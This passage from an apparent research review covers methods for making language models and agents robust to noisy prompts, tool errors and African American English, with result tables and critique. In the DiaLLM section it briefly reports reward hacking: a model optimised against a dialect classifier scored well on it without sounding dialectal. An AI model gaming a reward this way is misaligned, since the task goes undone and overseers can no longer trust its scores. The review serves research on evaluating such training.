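KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Training lowers the loss by moving the model's predictions after the noisy prompt closer to those after the clean prompt and further from those after the unrelated one.

Suppose a film review can only be positive or negative, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% after the clean prompt, 60% after the misspelled one and 20% after the unrelated one. The loss is 0.31 − 0.38, or −0.07. If training raises the probability after the misspelled prompt to 85% and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.01 − 0.98, or −0.97.

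The researchers trained on classification and similar tasks with definite answers, then tested the models on five classification datasets. They also tuned models in the ordinary way on noisy prompts, so readers can see what the contrastive method adds.

| Model | Training | Clean | Character errors | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 55.1% | 43.4% | 37.7% |
| Llama 7B | Ordinary tuning on noisy prompts | 57.3% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
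| Llama 7B | CoIPO | 67.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 75.3% | 72.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary tuning on noisy prompts | 77.9% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CoIPO | 83.9% | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 84.2% | 71.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Ordinary tuning on noisy prompts | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | CoIPO | 85.4% | 84.5% | 85.5% |

CoIPO had the highest accuracy in every column, but much of its advantage was unrelated to noise. For Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary tuning had already eliminated the loss from character errors, and CoIPO then raised accuracy by another 6 points on both clean and noisy prompts. For the 72B model, ordinary tuning recovered the 12 points lost to character errors, and CoIPO added less than half a point. A developer with a large model may therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary tuning on data that includes noisy prompts.

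These gains are far bigger than those in Alajrami and colleagues' study, probably in part because the training and test tasks were much more alike. The noise was similar too, since both training and testing used automatic changes to characters, words and sentences.

Yang, Li and colleagues looked for side effects by running clean tests of skills that the training hadn't covered. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on programming but rose from 70.1% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The 14B and 72B versions improved on both. Truthfulness scores rose or fell by up to 3 points, depending on the model and the measure. They conclude that the method doesn't harm other abilities, which is roughly right on average, but a developer would still need to check the skills their assistant depends on.

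### Training on paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to restate a multiple-choice question in their own words, write a paraphrase, confirm that they would choose the same option for both, and then answer.

The study reports consistency on a logarithmic scale. The table shows it converted back to the average spread, which is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of the same question. The accuracy figures cover all three wordings together.

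| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 points | 20.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 points | 16.3 points |
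| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. In maths, however, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, so some of the added consistency was in wrong answers. Choi calls the 5-point fall in accuracy minor, but few developers would accept it in exchange for a smaller spread.

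The Llama results also exaggerate how inconsistent that model normally is, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been fully reliable in one or two of the three wordings. This gave Llama more room to improve than the other two models had. The comparison is with untuned models, so some of the gains may come from practice on similar questions rather than from the paraphrase check. The study doesn't report accuracy on the original wording separately, so it can't show whether the training made models worse at questions they already handled.

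### Agents trained on altered tasks

ToolRL-DR applies the same idea to tool-using agents. Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers vary lighting, friction and other conditions in a simulator so that the real world seems like one more variation. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it chose the right tool and arguments for a task.

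Zhou and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 3B and an existing recipe that trains it on 4,000 clean tasks. They replaced all of these tasks with altered ones, divided evenly among 16 kinds of change, including typos, rephrased requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They left out runtime errors, such as a tool timing out, to test whether the training would carry over to them.

| Test | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
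|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typos in the request | 56.3% | 60.3% |
| Rephrased request | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Average loss from misleading metadata | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Average loss from runtime errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

Clean accuracy stayed level, and the loss from runtime errors shrank by about 27% even though the training data contained no such errors. The loss probably shrank because the model gave up less often after an error, in about 240 cases instead of 380. But wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. In a real shop, an agent that keeps trying with the wrong arguments could do more damage than one that gives up, though the benchmark gives no credit for stopping.

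The evidence that this training helps with noisy user messages is weak. The gains were eight of the 199 tasks (4 points) with typos and two tasks with rephrased requests, both well within the margin of error. A second model, trained on equal parts clean and altered tasks, scored 57.3% with typos and 62.3% with rephrased requests, no better than the model trained only on clean tasks. Typos made up only about a sixteenth of the altered tasks, roughly 250 examples, and training on more of them might produce a larger gain.

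Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that training on one kind of noise only partly substitutes for training on another. The model trained on clean data got 18.8% of the tasks with misleading metadata right. Training on altered text and duplicate tools raised this to 23.0%. Including misleading metadata as well, while keeping the training set the same size, raised it to 30.3%.

NoisyAgent extends this kind of training to whole conversations. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and 32B with a simulated user who could be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. The models' tools could also fail or return incomplete or misleading results. Each model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. When its success rate with a type of noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, the software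 made that noise harder and more common.

The table shows average results on the shop, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, comparing the method with the same reinforcement learning without noise. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench.

| Model | Training | Clean tests | Noisy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Without noise | 41.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | With noise | 42.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Without noise | 49.6% | 38.7% |
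| Qwen3 32B | With noise | 51.7% | 44.2% |

Training with noise raised success rates on both kinds of test, and more on the noisy ones. But on the shop tasks, it also made the 8B model's output about twice as long, even when there was no noise, which customers may not welcome.

Training on noisy attempts helped only when clean attempts were mixed in. On a set of food-delivery tasks, the 8B model completed 21.5% of the noisy tests after mixed training, 16.0% after training without noise and 13.3% when every attempt had noise. On clean tests, noise in every attempt lowered success from 22.3% to 14.8%. ToolRL-DR showed no such drop when all its training tasks were altered, perhaps because a single altered request is easier to learn from than a long conversation with repeated problems.

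The results provide little evidence about misspellings or dialect, because the simulated users changed what they communicated, not how they spelled it, and the tests combined user noise with tool noise. Some of the same researchers also created AgentNoiseBench, which uses kinds of noise similar to those in the training.

### Steering a model away from silent correction

Models can also "correct" a dialect without anyone asking them to. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six open-weight models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

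The researchers tried to change this preference with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. They started with AAE tweets and had Gemini translate them into SAE. The steering then took three steps:

1. They ran each model on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts, subtracted its internal activity on the SAE text from that on the AAE text, and averaged the results. This gave a direction in each layer that leads from SAE towards AAE.
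2. To find the layers that matter most, they scrambled the AAE features in the input and restored the original activity one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for an AAE continuation.
3. When the model ran on new text, they added the direction to its activity in those four layers, with more weight on the more important ones.

In the main test, each model received the start of a text and chose between a continuation in African American English and one in Standard American English. The table shows how often its choice matched the dialect of the text. The fine-tuned column gives the results for models that the researchers trained on continuations in the matching dialect instead of steering them.

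| Model | AAE text, unchanged | AAE text, fine-tuned | AAE text, steered | SAE text, unchanged | SAE text, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
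| Mistral 24B | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Steering beat fine-tuning for every model and lowered scores on SAE texts by at most 3 points. It also made the models more likely to assign the same sentiment to the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed by no more than 2.5 points. The largest side effect was in Phi-3, where steering made SAE text 19% harder to predict.

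Gemma's result is less certain than the others. The unchanged model chose the AAE continuation 42.9% of the time in this test but 63.4% of the time in the paper's larger audit. The two tests used different samples of tweets, but samples of this size should rarely differ by 20 points.

Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. Because the speakers belonged to the team, a replication with outside speakers would be worthwhile.

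Steering should help most when an assistant continues or edits a user's text. The case for steering an assistant's own replies is weaker, because in earlier research AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used. Steering might also improve simulated users, which tend to drift towards standard English when playing AAE speakers, but nobody appears to have tested this.

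### Understanding a dialect and writing it

*DiaLLM* separates the two abilities by following models through several stages of training. The researchers first trained three small open-weight models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. They then tuned the models on answers that *Multi-VALUE* had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they compared three methods of rewarding dialectal output, two of which used a classifier that detects up to 135 dialect features.

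The last stage barely affected how well the models understood dialect. Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified the sentiment of 81.5% of Indian English texts before it and between 81.0% and 82.6% afterwards, depending on the method. The stage also visibly changed how the models wrote, which the comprehension scores did not reflect.

Higher reward for dialect features didn't mean more convincing dialect. The method that optimised most aggressively for the classifier's reward produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers, and neither human nor model judges rated its output the most dialectal. The model had apparently learned to score well on the classifier without sounding like the dialect to anyone else. The human check was small, with two speakers per variety and 25 prompts.

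This training also made the models worse at standard English. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Gemma 3 4B fell from 62.8% to 50.6% after the first stage and never recovered more than about 2 points in the version of the training that didn't target a single variety. Qwen3 8B fell from 68.4% to 59.1% and recovered about half of the loss.

### From synthetic errors to real users

Developers mostly train on synthetic errors, so it matters whether the benefits carry over to errors that people make. Some evidence from translation suggests they do. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained models on text with a small number of random character errors. The models handled misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history much better, and they translated clean text as well as before.

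Belinkov and Bisk had found no such benefit from training on keyboard typos. The results may differ because Karpukhin and colleagues combined missing, extra, replaced and swapped letters, whereas the keyboard typos only replaced letters. If so, variety in the training errors matters more than imitating human typing exactly.

Chat assistants and agents still need an equivalent test. Alajrami and colleagues, Yang, Li and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all trained on errors generated by programs or models and tested on the same kind. Wikipedia misspellings would be an improvement, but they come from people writing an encyclopaedia rather than customers typing on a phone.

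Researchers could build a better test by collecting messages that people typed to an assistant and asking the writers to confirm what they meant. They could then give the messages as typed and the clean versions to the original model, to the same model with a corrector, and to a model trained on synthetic errors. They would also need to report accuracy on the clean versions and any names or codes that the corrector changed.

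To test whole conversations, they could randomly assign live customers to one of the three systems and compare how many tasks each system completes, how many turns it takes and how often it acts on a wrong value. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so the experiment wouldn't need a clean version of anyone's messages. It would also include both customers who notice and correct a misunderstanding and customers who don't.
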